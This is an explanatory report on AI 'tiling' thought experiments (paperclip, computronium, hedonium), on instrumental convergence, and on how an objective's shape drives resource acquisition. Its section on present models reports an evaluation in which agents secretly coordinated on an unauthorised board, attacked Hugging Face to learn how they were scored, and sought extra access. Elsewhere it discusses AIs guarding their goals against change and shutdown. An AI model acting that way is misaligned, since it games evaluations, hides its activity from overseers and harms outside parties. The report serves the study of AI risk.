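# Tiling scenarios: AI systems that convert all available matter to one purpose, what that would cost physically, and what it would be worth

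## What a tiling scenario claims, and how to state one precisely

A tiling scenario is a thought experiment in which a very capable AI turns all the matter it can reach into copies of one product, which fill the available space like identical tiles covering a floor. In the best-known version the product is paperclips. In others it is computer hardware or tiny minds in a state of bliss. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued over these scenarios since at least 2001, mostly to work out what an AI might aim at and what would happen if nobody could stop it.

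The AI in the story is an *optimiser*: a system that picks the actions it expects to score highest on its *objective*, which is whatever it is trying to bring about for its own sake. Writers often express the objective as a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number. For a paperclip maker the number can simply be the count of paperclips. A high score is no praise; it means only that the world contains a lot of the product. (The phrase "tiling agents" belongs to a different subject, a problem in the theory of self-modifying programs about when a program can trust a successor that reasons as it does.)

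### Paperclips, and then squiggles

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the paperclip example in two ways in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The paper first lists ways in which a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, would differ from ordinary technology, including that it need not have humanlike motives. It could serve humanity with no desire to rebel, or it could have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist every attempt to change that goal. Bostrom later named this idea the *orthogonality thesis*: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final objective.

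A few pages later, Bostrom imagined the disaster. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a goal system and creates a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It transforms first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Retellings tend to drop two details. Nobody in Bostrom's text asks for paperclips, so the over-literal machine obeying a foolish order is a later addition. The Earth also turns into factories, not paperclips, and Bostrom left open how much of the planet would eventually become paperclips. He next described a subtler failure, a world that people today might judge desirable but that has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

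It is less clear who thought of the example first. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* entry credited Bostrom's paper. A later version of the entry appeared on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Editors there changed the credit to conversations around 2003 between Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They later changed it to a message Yudkowsky sent to the mailing list of the extropians, a circle of technological optimists, without giving its date. Bostrom's paper is the safer place to start because it has a date and a fixed wording.

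Yudkowsky was using the example by February 2004 at the latest. *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a mailing-list message, replies to Keith Henson, who had suggested that a machine that thought about the purpose of paperclips might switch to plastic, branch out into report covers, and finally give up on paper and make magnetic media. Yudkowsky asked why any of that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. Henson had given the machine a human's reason for making paperclips, which is that papers need holding together. Yudkowsky's machine neither has nor needs that reason, so thinking about what paperclips are for gives it no grounds to stop making them.

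The disagreement about the lesson matters more in practice than the one about priority. According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* entry, many readers took the story to be about an AI explicitly instructed to make paperclips. That would be a failure of *outer alignment*, in which people specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a failure of *inner alignment*, in which people aim at some other goal and the AI's internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to any human. The new name, *squiggle maximiser*, fits this reading. It refers to an AI whose training left it valuing some tiny, repeatable pattern that is worthless to humans, a molecular squiggle that might happen to be shaped like a paperclip.

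Bostrom's 2003 wording fits the first reading better but allows either. The two readings call for different remedies, because better instructions help if the instructions were the problem but not if training produces goals that nobody wrote down. How the system acquired its objective makes no difference to the physics of the conversion.

### Computronium and the Riemann hypothesis

The computing version began as an engineering idea, not a warning. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus worked at MIT on cellular automata, grids of simple cells that each update their state based only on neighbouring cells. In 1991 they proposed *computronium*, a hypothetical form of "programmable matter" that could be used to model virtually any real object.

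They had built a modest machine related to it, the CAM-8. Margolus describes the CAM-8 as a tool for investigating the kind of fine-grained parallelism found in nature. He recalls that DARPA, the American defence research agency, cancelled its parallel-processing projects before anyone had built a CAM-8 large enough for his real purpose. Toffoli (2021) lists the machine under "programmable matter" in his CV.

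When someone on the extropians' list asked in November 1998 where the word "computronium" came from, Leitl (1998) replied with a passage from a chapter that Margolus was about to publish. In it, Margolus expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be large crystals of identical computing elements, because identical elements are easier to control, design, build and test. Programmers would put any irregularities into the software. With elements the size of molecules, a small chunk of computronium would have more memory and processing power than all the world's computers of 1998 combined. The chapter, *Crystalline Computation*, gives the physical reason for this design. Microscopic physics works by local interactions, and its steps are invertible, meaning that one can always work out the previous state from the present one. Hardware with the same structure can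 in principle perform more logic operations in less space and time, with less energy lost as heat, than any other kind of computer.

*Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky's book-length manual on giving AI systems benevolent goals, defines computronium as matter transformed into a maximally efficient computer. The material appears alongside a dead solar system in a warning about AI design. What qualifies as computronium depends on the technology one assumes. Yudkowsky considered a mechanical computer with hundreds or thousands of atoms in each working part too primitive, and pictured a three-dimensional cellular automaton in which every atom carries computational meaning.

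In the same manual he set out the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. As a step towards the answer, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computronium and exterminates humanity along the way. (The idea may go back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in a slightly different phrasing, as the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* entry suggests.)

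Yudkowsky described this scenario in answer to a worry that people kept raising with him, and he thought most of them were wrong about where the danger lay. He did not present it as the likely fate of a well-designed AI. He saw two ways the catastrophe could happen.

In one, the AI treats the proof as a service to people and fails to notice that its method kills them. He found this improbable. A crude check on how many grams of matter an action affects would prompt the AI to examine the consequences more closely. An AI able to convert a solar system would also be intelligent enough to recognize that doing so is unfriendly. And smaller mistakes of the same type would have appeared in the laboratory long before.

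In the other, the designers make the proof the AI's own top goal. He called this "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he kept meeting milder forms of it among people who wanted to control AIs. They proposed to give the AI, as an end, something they themselves valued as a means. The AI then lacks the context that made the means worth having. In this case, the missing context is that a proof needs someone to report it to, and that nobody wants one "badly enough to kill six billion people to get it".

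An article in Futurismic (2011) argues that no arrangement of matter is best for every computation. The closer a computation is to what a lump of matter would do anyway, the fewer resources it takes, so the ideal arrangement varies enormously from task to task. This objection seems right, and it conflicts less with Margolus's case for crystals than it might appear to, since his case rests on the same match between computation and physics. A tiling scenario doesn't need a material that is best for everything, because an optimiser with one task needs only matter that does that task about as well as matter can, however badly it does others.

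### Hedonium

In the third family of scenarios, the AI produces experience. *Hedonium* is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as it can. Bostrom (2014) described an AI whose final goal is hedonism, so only pleasure raises its score. (The passage circulates under the title *Science AMA series*, after a Reddit question session, but its page number, 140, suggests that it comes from his book *Superintelligence*, published the same year.) This AI might fill the universe with hedonium by first producing computronium and then using it to run digital minds in a state of euphoria.

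The AI would then try to use fewer resources for each mind. A mind that exists only to feel good doesn't need memory, sensory perception, language or the faculties that plan and control action, so the AI might keep only the reward circuitry. It might simulate that circuitry coarsely, leaving out the lower-level workings of the neurons. It could store the results of repeated computations in a table and look them up, and many minds could share most of their underlying machinery. Bostrom argued that such tricks could greatly increase the amount of pleasure produced from a given stock of resources.

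In the passage, the AI takes the shortcuts that do not spoil the pleasure *according to its definition of pleasure*. If that definition is wrong, and a stripped circuit that reads from a lookup table feels nothing, the AI could fill its region with such circuits and succeed completely by its own measure without producing any pleasure. Philosophers disagree about whether hedonium would be good even if the definition were right.

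### Five claims in one story

Told in one breath, a tiling scenario sounds like a single prediction. It makes five claims:

1. The optimiser has this objective.
2. The objective rewards unlimited acquisition, so that more resources always mean a higher score.
3. The conversion is physically possible.
4. Nothing stops it.
5. The result is bad.

A reader can accept one of these claims and reject another without contradiction. In 2001, Yudkowsky assumed that a sufficiently advanced AI could convert the solar system and that this would be a catastrophe, but he doubted that anyone competent would build an AI with such a goal. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that nothing would stop the AI, because the first superintelligence might well have no rival and could thwart any attempt to block its top goal. Someone who finds that argument too hasty can still agree with him that an AI could have the goal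 of making paperclips.

People can also agree on what would happen in a tiling scenario but disagree about whether it would be good. Some theories value intelligence for its own sake, and the Alignment Forum's *Computronium* entry lists those of Hugo de Garis and of Yudkowsky before 2001 as examples. Under such a theory, turning all matter into computronium that runs an AI may count as a good outcome.

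The full story requires all of the first four claims to hold, so modest doubts add up. If, for illustration, a reader gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, they should give the full story a chance of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. But this arithmetic can reassure people more than it should, because even part of the story could be fatal. An optimiser that physics prevents from ever leaving the Earth may still kill everyone on it. So it is best to ask separately whether conversion is possible on the Earth's surface, in the solar system and beyond it.

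The claim that the result is bad should also be split into parts. One is the loss of whatever the conversion destroys, including people. Another is the value of what replaces it. Paperclips presumably have no value, so nothing offsets the loss, but hedonium might have value that offsets at least some of it.

The rest of this report deals mostly with three of the five claims: that the objective rewards unlimited acquisition, that the conversion is physically possible, and that the result is bad. Argument and arithmetic can make progress on these. The other two, about what objective an actual AI ends up with and whether anyone could stop it, depend on how people build and guard particular systems, so physical calculations can't settle them.

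### Clip, Proof and Bliss

To check a scenario, we need to know what the optimiser is counting. "It makes paperclips" doesn't specify how big the paperclips are, or whether one still counts after the AI has melted it down. The test cases are three imaginary optimisers, one from each family.

*Clip* scores one point for every one-gram steel paperclip in existence. It has an *arbitrary objective*, meaning one that nobody chose for its worth and that has no evident value to anyone else.

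*Proof* scores one point for every mathematical step it checks, where a step is a single line of a proof and checking it means confirming that it follows from the lines before. Proof is adapted from the Riemann catastrophe, but its goal is a running count, which is never complete, instead of the proof of one theorem. A theorem stays proved, and Yudkowsky pointed out that once an AI has fulfilled a goal that no later event can undo, its continued existence does nothing more for that goal.

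*Bliss* scores outcomes by the total pleasure that all the minds it creates ever experience. It is Bostrom's hedonist AI, and it has the same problem of defining pleasure.

All three have an *unbounded objective*, meaning that more of the product always scores higher and the score has no upper limit. They differ in which resource limits the score. Clip is scored on objects, and an object needs its material for as long as it exists, so Clip's final score depends on how much iron it can get. Proof and Bliss are scored on events, and the same hardware can check another step or feel another second of pleasure tomorrow, as long as something keeps it running. Their scores grow at a rate that depends on the amount of matter they have, but the final total depends on the supply of usable energy.

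### How many paperclips are in the Earth

The numbers in this subject are too long to write out, so this report uses powers of ten. 10^3 is a one followed by three zeros, or a thousand, and 10^24 is a one followed by twenty-four zeros. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding their exponents, so 10^24 × 10^3 = 10^27. 10^27 looks close to 10^24 but is a thousand times larger. A negative exponent means dividing one by that power of ten, so 10^-3 is one divided by 10^3, or a thousandth.

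The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, on his blog, pictured the paperclip maximiser destroying the entire Earth to get more iron. The crudest limit on Clip is the number of paperclips that all this iron would make. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10^24 kg, and roughly a third of that, 2 × 10^24 kg, is iron. Steel is nearly all iron, so a kilogram of iron makes about a thousand one-gram clips, and the total is about 2 × 10^27 paperclips.

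The world's steelworks produce about two billion tonnes a year, or 2 × 10^12 kg. At that rate the job would take a trillion years, so Clip would have to build far more industry than exists today. The figure of 2 × 10^27 holds only if none of the iron stays behind in the machines and Clip can reach the iron, most of which lies in the core, under 2,900 kilometres of rock.

The number of copies depends heavily on how the product is specified. If the product is a squiggle of a thousand iron atoms, which weighs about 9 × 10^-23 kg, the same iron yields about 2 × 10^46 copies. The AI's score rises by a factor of 10^19, although the AI uses no more matter. A large number of copies is therefore very weak evidence that an optimiser has used much of the universe.

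### Energy, entropy and what actually runs out

Iron says nothing about how much Proof or Bliss can achieve. That takes a few ideas from physics.

A *joule* is about the energy it takes to lift a 100-gram apple one metre. A *watt* is a rate of one joule per second. A resting person gives off about 100 watts, or about 8.6 million joules a day, which has to come from food. Temperatures here are in *kelvin*, which has degrees the same size as Celsius but starts from absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. Water freezes at 273 K, and a comfortable room is about 293 K.

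Energy is conserved, so when a cup of coffee cools, every joule it loses is still in the room, in slightly warmer air. But no engine in the room can use that energy, so the coffee has lost *free energy*, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. An engine that takes heat from something at temperature T_hot and releases waste heat into surroundings at T_cold can turn at most the fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot into work. A joule of heat can therefore do more work when its source is much hotter than the surroundings. In a room at 293 K, the limit is 21% for heat from boiling water at 373 K and about 95% for heat at the temperature of the Sun's surface, roughly 5,800 K.

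*Entropy* measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same from outside. If there are W of them, all equally likely, the entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and ln is the natural logarithm. At a surrounding temperature T, the free energy of a system with energy E is E − TS, so at a given energy, a system with more entropy can do less work. The total entropy of a system and its surroundings never goes down, except for tiny chance fluctuations, which is why coffee that has cooled to room temperature doesn't heat up again on its own.

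We can also measure entropy in *bits*, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to determine the exact arrangement. If we know that 100 coins in a box are all heads up, we need no further answers, so the entropy of the pattern is zero. After a good shake we need 100 answers, one for each coin, which is the maximum for this box. *Negentropy* is the difference between the most entropy a system could have and the entropy it has. Shaking the box therefore reduces its negentropy from 100 bits to zero without changing the weight of the coins.

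An optimiser draws its usable energy from that gap. At a surrounding temperature T, each bit of negentropy can yield at most kT ln 2 joules of work. This is also the Landauer limit, the least heat a computer releases when it erases one bit. Because the maximum is proportional to T, the same amount of negentropy can yield more work in warm surroundings than in cold ones. Clip could in principle finish its paperclips, lose its remaining free energy, and keep its score for as long as the steel lasts, but Proof and Bliss stop scoring when the gap closes, however much matter they own.

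## Does the objective reward taking every available resource?

Clip, Proof and Bliss can always use more matter or energy, but only because we gave them objectives of that kind. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has no use for a second boiler once the room reaches that temperature. We should check whether an AI's objective gives it any reason to convert a planet before working out what the conversion would take.

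### From any goal to every resource

People who expect tiling usually rely on two theses, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Bostrom argued for both in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis, which allows a superintelligence to want nothing but paperclips, rests on two premises. The first is that intelligence here means skill at predicting what will happen and finding actions that bring about a chosen result. The second is that this skill works equally well for any result, much as a route planner can find the way to a hospital or a casino. If both premises hold, a system can become highly capable without its objective getting any better. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates the idea to David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions.

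Some philosophers think that anyone who grasps a moral truth is moved by it, and they will deny that the skill works equally well for every result. Even if both premises are accepted, they show only that a superintelligent paperclip maker is possible. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, mentions but sets aside two reasons to doubt that one is likely. A very capable system might have no desires at all, and a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something random.

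Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why an AI would take every available resource, whatever its goal. Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all AIs would try to improve themselves, because a permanent improvement keeps helping them pursue their goals. He also expected them to guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. His example in *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a chess robot. More computing power and money for chess books and tutors would help it, so its harmless-looking goal gives it reasons to break into computers and rob banks. It would also rather acquire resources early, because it could use them for longer and keep them away from competitors.

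Bostrom gave the argument its general form. Certain things, including resources, would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goals, across a wide range of goals and situations. Intelligent agents tend to do what raises that chance, so many of them are likely to pursue those things.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this argument runs together the claims that power is useful to many agents, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation states, which seek power without destroying every competitor. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*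 (2026) points out that something that serves one of an agent's goals need not serve its goals as a whole.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to Clip. Omohundro's robot robs the bank, and Thorstad doesn't, because the robot cares only about chess. Clip also has only one objective, so we can work out from the shape of that objective whether it ever stops acquiring resources.

### What another tonne of iron is worth

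An optimiser will take every resource it can get if each extra amount, however small, raises its expected score and nothing in the score counts against taking it.

Clip's objective is a plain count of paperclips. The last gram of iron in the Earth's core adds exactly as much to the count as the first gram from a scrapyard, so there is no natural place to stop. A plain count also makes Clip willing to gamble recklessly. If Clip had already turned all the Earth's iron into 2 × 10^27 paperclips, it would risk them all on a venture in space with a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing 10^30, because the expected result is 10^28 paperclips, five times what it has. Proof and Bliss also have plain counts, of steps and of pleasure, and would take equivalent bets.

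Diminishing returns make an optimiser more cautious about gambling. Suppose its score is the base-10 logarithm of the number of paperclips, so that going from 10^27 to 10^28 adds one point, the same as going from ten to a hundred. The Earth's paperclips then score about 27.3, while a one-in-a-hundred chance of scoring 30, with a single paperclip left if the venture fails, has an expected score of only 0.3. Such an optimiser would be wary of fighting anyone who might win. But each further paperclip still adds to the score, so if nobody can resist, the optimiser still converts the whole planet.

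An upper limit on the score doesn't prevent tiling by itself either. Suppose n paperclips score n/(n + 1,000,000). A million paperclips score 0.5, a billion score about 0.999, and no number scores 1, so the optimiser can always raise its score by making more. An unbounded objective, like those of Clip, Proof and Bliss, is therefore enough to produce tiling but isn't necessary.

We want an objective that an AI can complete. "At least a million paperclips" sets a finite target. A million one-gram paperclips weigh a tonne, about as much as a small car, and once they exist, more steel adds nothing. However, the AI can't be completely sure that they exist.

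### A million paperclips, counted very carefully

Suppose an AI wants exactly a million paperclips and has made them. It may still have miscounted, its camera may be faulty, or someone may have tampered with its memory. Suppose also that its chance of having counted correctly is 1 − e^(−r), where e is about 2.718 and r is the amount of resources spent on checking. Each unit of r cuts the remaining chance of error to about 37% of what it was.

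Going from r units to r + 1 raises the chance of being right by e^(−r) − e^(−(r+1)), or about 0.632 × e^(−r). This gain shrinks fast as r grows but never reaches zero.

| Units spent on checking | Chance that the count is wrong | Gain from one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0043 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10^-5 | 2.9 × 10^-5 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10^-9 | 1.3 × 10^-9 |
| 50 | 1.9 × 10^-22 | 1.2 × 10^-22 |

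Nothing else in the objective outweighs these gains, however tiny they get, so the AI keeps building cameras, scales and computers until they cover the planet, even though it has made only one tonne of paperclips. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this kind of failure infrastructure profusion. The Riemann catastrophe also recurs, because an AI that must be certain of its proof can always check it again.

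Small changes to the objective stop the AI from taking every available resource. If a penalty c is subtracted from the score for each unit used, the AI stops when more checking would add less to the score than the penalty removes, which happens at r = ln(1/c) units. A penalty of a millionth of a point per unit stops it at about 14 units, and a penalty a million times smaller stops it at about 28.

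Those reassuring figures assume that doubt falls exponentially, as it does when checks are independent. It doesn't when they share a flaw, as a thousand cameras of the same bad design would. If the chance of error fell only as 1/(1 + r), the AI would build roughly 1/√c units, where c is the penalty per unit. That is a thousand units if c is a millionth and a million if c is a trillionth. Even a million cameras would use far less matter than a planet contains.

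The penalty also has to apply to everything the AI causes. If it applies only to hardware the AI owns, the AI scores highest by building a second machine that it doesn't own and having that machine do the checking.

Another option is a threshold, where any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success gets full marks. The AI reaches that threshold at ln 1,000, or about 7 units, and further checking doesn't change the score. A plan that uses seven units therefore scores the same as one that uses the whole Earth, and an AI that chooses at random between equally scored plans could choose the one that uses the Earth.

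*Satisficing*, the economists' term for accepting any option that is good enough, has the same flaw. Building an unrestricted optimiser and letting it handle the task would often be good enough, so the AI could choose that plan. A rule that breaks ties in favour of the plan that uses fewer resources would fix this, and it amounts to the smallest possible penalty on resource use.

Even without any of this, taking resources is risky for the AI. If each additional unit carries a one-in-a-billion risk that somebody notices and scraps the paperclips, the AI does best to stop at about 20 units. But if the extra resources also help it fend off whoever might notice, the risk becomes a reason to take more.

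Some objectives discourage taking resources. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* entry gives the examples of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible and one that aims to be as unintelligent as possible. Neither is likely to be sold as a product, but they show that the claim about "almost any objective" has exceptions.

### Discounts, deadlines and fences

Many AI researchers give their systems a *discounted* objective, on which later results count for less. Suppose a paperclip loses 1% of its value to Clip with each year of delay, compounded. Clip would still give up a million paperclips today to turn all the Earth's iron into paperclips, as long as the job took less than about 4,900 years. Even if a paperclip lost half its value every day, Clip would make the trade if the job took up to 71 days.

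So ordinary discounting does little to protect the Earth, though it greatly reduces the incentive to expand beyond it. At 1% a year, a paperclip made 100,000 years from now, about the time light takes to cross the Milky Way, is worth 10^-436 of a paperclip today. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so Clip could never make enough paperclips that late to make up the difference. It might still send probes if doing so used no resources, but it wouldn't give up a single paperclip at home to send them.

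A cruder way to limit an AI's incentive to take resources is to give it a short-term goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so even a coffee robot has a reason to survive. But as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes, that reason lasts only until the robot has fetched the coffee. A goal that rewards speed can also limit the incentive. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or repurposing your atoms would be irrational for it, because that would delay the milk.

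Limiting the objective to one place only partly limits the resources an AI has reason to take. Suppose the AI scores only the paperclips inside one warehouse. Once the warehouse is full, more steel is useless. But the AI can still draw on the whole world for ways to fill the warehouse and keep it full. If it wants to be as sure as possible that the paperclips will still be there tomorrow, it again has a reason to add inspection equipment, and also guards. A deadline of Friday noon has less of this problem, because nothing the AI does afterward can change how many paperclips existed then.

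### Do most goals really lead there?

So far we have chosen the objective ourselves. The philosophical dispute is mostly about what we could predict if we knew nothing about it.

Gallow calls his superintelligence Sia and treats her desires as a random sample from all possible desires. They can concern anything, including the actions she takes to reach an outcome. In any choice between two actions, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, because every set of desires that favours calculating π over seizing humanity's atoms has an equally likely counterpart that favours seizing them. If she has three options, she has at least a 25% chance of picking any given one, and if she has four, at least 12.5%.

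Gallow does find some biases. Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires, and give her more choices later. But wanting more choices isn't the same as wanting to live. In Gallow's version of Russian roulette, the safe option ends the game, while surviving a shot lets her choose again. Most of the possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so a Sia who picks a plan and sticks to it will probably pull it.

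A reader on LessWrong objected that the one-off choices are irrelevant to instrumental convergence, which is about getting into a better position for later, and that none of the examples involves anything like acquiring resources. Gallow replied that he had only started with the easy cases and had then extended the results to sequences of choices. He added that he wanted to prove results about every decision rather than one example.

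The complaint still has some force, though. If Sia is as likely to loathe collecting iron as to love it, then on average Sia's desires will favor collecting iron no more than avoiding it. But an objective that counts only what exists at the end includes no dislike of the collecting itself.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, scores only final outcomes, and his conclusion is more favorable to the thesis. He models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events. The agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. When one branch offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take it. When a branch widens the range in every direction, as more money, energy or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to take it. Tarsney admits that real choices are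 rarely this simple, since most options make some outcomes possible and rule out others.

He also proves that no ranking by power can cover every case. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and must choose between two branches. On the "veto" branch, it can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. On the "boost" branch, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a 25% chance. An agent that would be satisfied with any outcome but one prefers the veto, because it can rule that outcome out, while the boost leaves an 8% chance of it. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the boost, because it gives that outcome a 25% chance and the veto gives it only 11%. Which branch gives more power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes would satisfy the agent.

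These puzzles become less serious when an agent can bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that most agents of this kind would want such power unless they had to give up a great deal to get it or were already doing very well without it. He thinks we may learn rather little from instrumental convergence in a crowded world where nobody can hope for anything like that power.

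In a tiling scenario, the claim that an AI would seek every available resource depends partly on the claim that nothing could stop it. Most objectives would fairly easily give an AI reason to seek resources if it faced no opposition, but that reason may be weaker if rivals could stop it. A reader who multiplies separate probabilities for the two claims should account for this dependence.

Thorstad finds some older theorems less impressive. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues took a small artificial world, shuffled the rewards among its states, and showed that in most of the shuffled versions an agent does better by keeping its options open than by entering a shutdown state that leads nowhere. Thorstad suggests replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem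 implies that most agents will go there. Unless dangerous AIs really can be neutralised this easily, counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. He has some sympathy for the idea that a sophisticated agent would see through the trick, but that would also remove the support for the original argument about shutdown.

Another objection concerns time. An optimiser that needs centuries to tile its surroundings must keep the same objective throughout, and Bostrom and Omohundro both expected it to guard that objective. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, denies that rationality requires this. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping it isn't a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has.

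In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one reader thought this was a debate over words. The reader argued that we should fear entities that want something in the way that Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, whether or not we call that a goal. Another objection was that AIs may judge the whole future by the values they have now. Such an AI maximises the expected sum of V₀(s_t), where s_t is the state of the world at time t and V₀ is the AI's current valuation of it. Clip is an AI of this kind, and if it stopped caring about paperclips, there would be fewer of them, which is worse by its current values. The paper may well be right about rationality, but it gives us no reason to expect Clip to let its objective change.

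Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) that the case for convergence needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that neither probability-based nor fit-based accounts support the frightening conclusions. This objection doesn't apply to Clip, because its objective already defines promotion as increasing the expected number of paperclips. The critics have seriously weakened the claim that almost any mind would take over the world, but they haven't shown that a mind whose goal is to maximize a simple count would hold back.

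### Would training produce a count?

Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting the parameters of a large network until its outputs score well on a training objective, rather than by programming an objective into it directly. The resulting network may itself optimise for some objective, in which case *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls it a *mesa-optimizer*. Its objective only has to agree with the training objective on the training data, so inner alignment, the match between the two, can fail (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Evolution is the standard example. It shaped people to leave more offspring, which they did by pursuing pleasure, love and curiosity. After they invented contraception, they kept pursuing the pleasure without having the offspring.

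Small systems have gone wrong in this way. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, then stripped new environments bare. He thinks that such errors become rarer as systems train on a wider range of material, and that no known example comes close to the scale that the catastrophic arguments require.

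An AI with a strange objective won't necessarily convert all available matter to one purpose. Its objective might be one it can finish, or it might include a great many different things. To predict tiling, we need some reason to expect training to favour objectives of making as many of one thing as possible.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that more intelligent minds represent the world in a more compressed way, and that their goals should get simpler too because goals are among the things they represent. One kind of simple goal lets a mind score each region of space separately, and the simplest of these concern very small regions. Making molecular squiggles could be such a goal, since a mind can check a single cubic nanometre for one, but justice can't be assessed at that scale. Ngo sees some support for his argument in the philosophers who start with ordinary human values, reflect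 at length, and end up at least partly in favour of filling the universe with hedonium.

If the total score is the sum of the scores for small regions, tiling follows almost directly, because the optimiser finds the arrangement that scores best in one region and copies it into all the others.

Readers objected to nearly every step. One pointed out that a compressed representation is not the same as a simple goal. A network that reduces a photograph to "dog" gives a very short description, but it needs an enormously complicated function to produce it. The same reader noted that image networks detect small patches in their early layers and larger features, such as dogs, in their later ones, so if AIs care about the features in their later layers, they should care about large things. Ngo answered that the representation of a dog includes everything the network needs to use the concept, including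 fur and barking, and he agreed that he should spell out the link between compression and simple goals. Others said that a mind with plenty of storage has no reason to keep compressing once this makes it worse at its job, and that only a small minority of philosophers want hedonium.

The objectors have the stronger case, at least for now. Ngo has described one way a mind could come to value tiny repeated patterns, but he hasn't shown that minds tend to develop that way.

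Yudkowsky reaches small squiggles by a different argument. Many objectives give one point per thing, so an AI scores the most by making each thing as small as it can be while still counting. When someone asked him how likely a misaligned superintelligence is to value mainly tiny squiggles, he gave odds of one to three, or a probability of one in four. He said he had never considered the question before that day, and that one in four didn't sound off by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. Changing the odds by a factor of a hundred each way gives probabilities from 0.3% to 97%, so it would be unwise to rely on his estimate.

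His argument doesn't depend on the squiggles' size either. It requires only that the product be worthless even on a very broad-minded view of value, so the squiggles could be giant mechanical clocks. He also said he wouldn't be shocked if an AI's goals turned out to be far more complicated than human ones. Size does matter for the checks in this report, because it determines how many copies a planet yields. Whether the AI's objective depends on the number of copies at all matters even more.

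### What present models do

We can at least look at how current systems behave. Thorstad tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already well behind the best when he wrote, on Russell's example of a goal gone wrong. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

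Thorstad takes this as a sign that language models won't interpret a badly stated goal as literally as AIs do in the old stories. He's probably right, but one conversation shows only that the model can tell what people would object to. A paperclip maker would need to know that too in order to succeed.

A much less comforting case comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws. Some of the tasks could not be solved legitimately. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR found that about 1,200 agents had been trading messages on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR judged that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer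 worked.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, was struck by how much the agents did for general reasons. For instance, they put a lot of effort into getting better internet access because it might be useful to the group, without a specific idea of how it would help them cheat.

This closely resembles the million-paperclip example. Each agent had a finite task, yet the group took over outside computers, partly to learn how it would be scored. So an AI can start collecting resources without an unbounded objective, and instrumental convergence is no longer purely a philosophical conjecture. But the episode doesn't show that the agents would have taken resources without limit. They sought things that might help with their tasks, and we don't know where they would have stopped.

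Tests on present models are also limited evidence about a far stronger system, and they could understate or overstate the risk. A model that behaves well today has never been able to bring about nearly any outcome it likes, which is the situation where Tarsney expects the pull of power to be greatest. A stronger model might also notice that it is being tested. But some of today's failures may come only from confusion that a better model would not have, and developers may train later models quite differently.

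A more useful experiment would test the shape of the objective directly by giving an agent a finite target, letting it buy as many extra checks as it likes, and varying the price. An agent that stops after fourteen checks when they are cheap and after seven when they cost a thousand times as much is trading cost against certainty as the arithmetic predicts. An agent that keeps buying at any price would be cause for concern.

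## The price of computation in energy and matter

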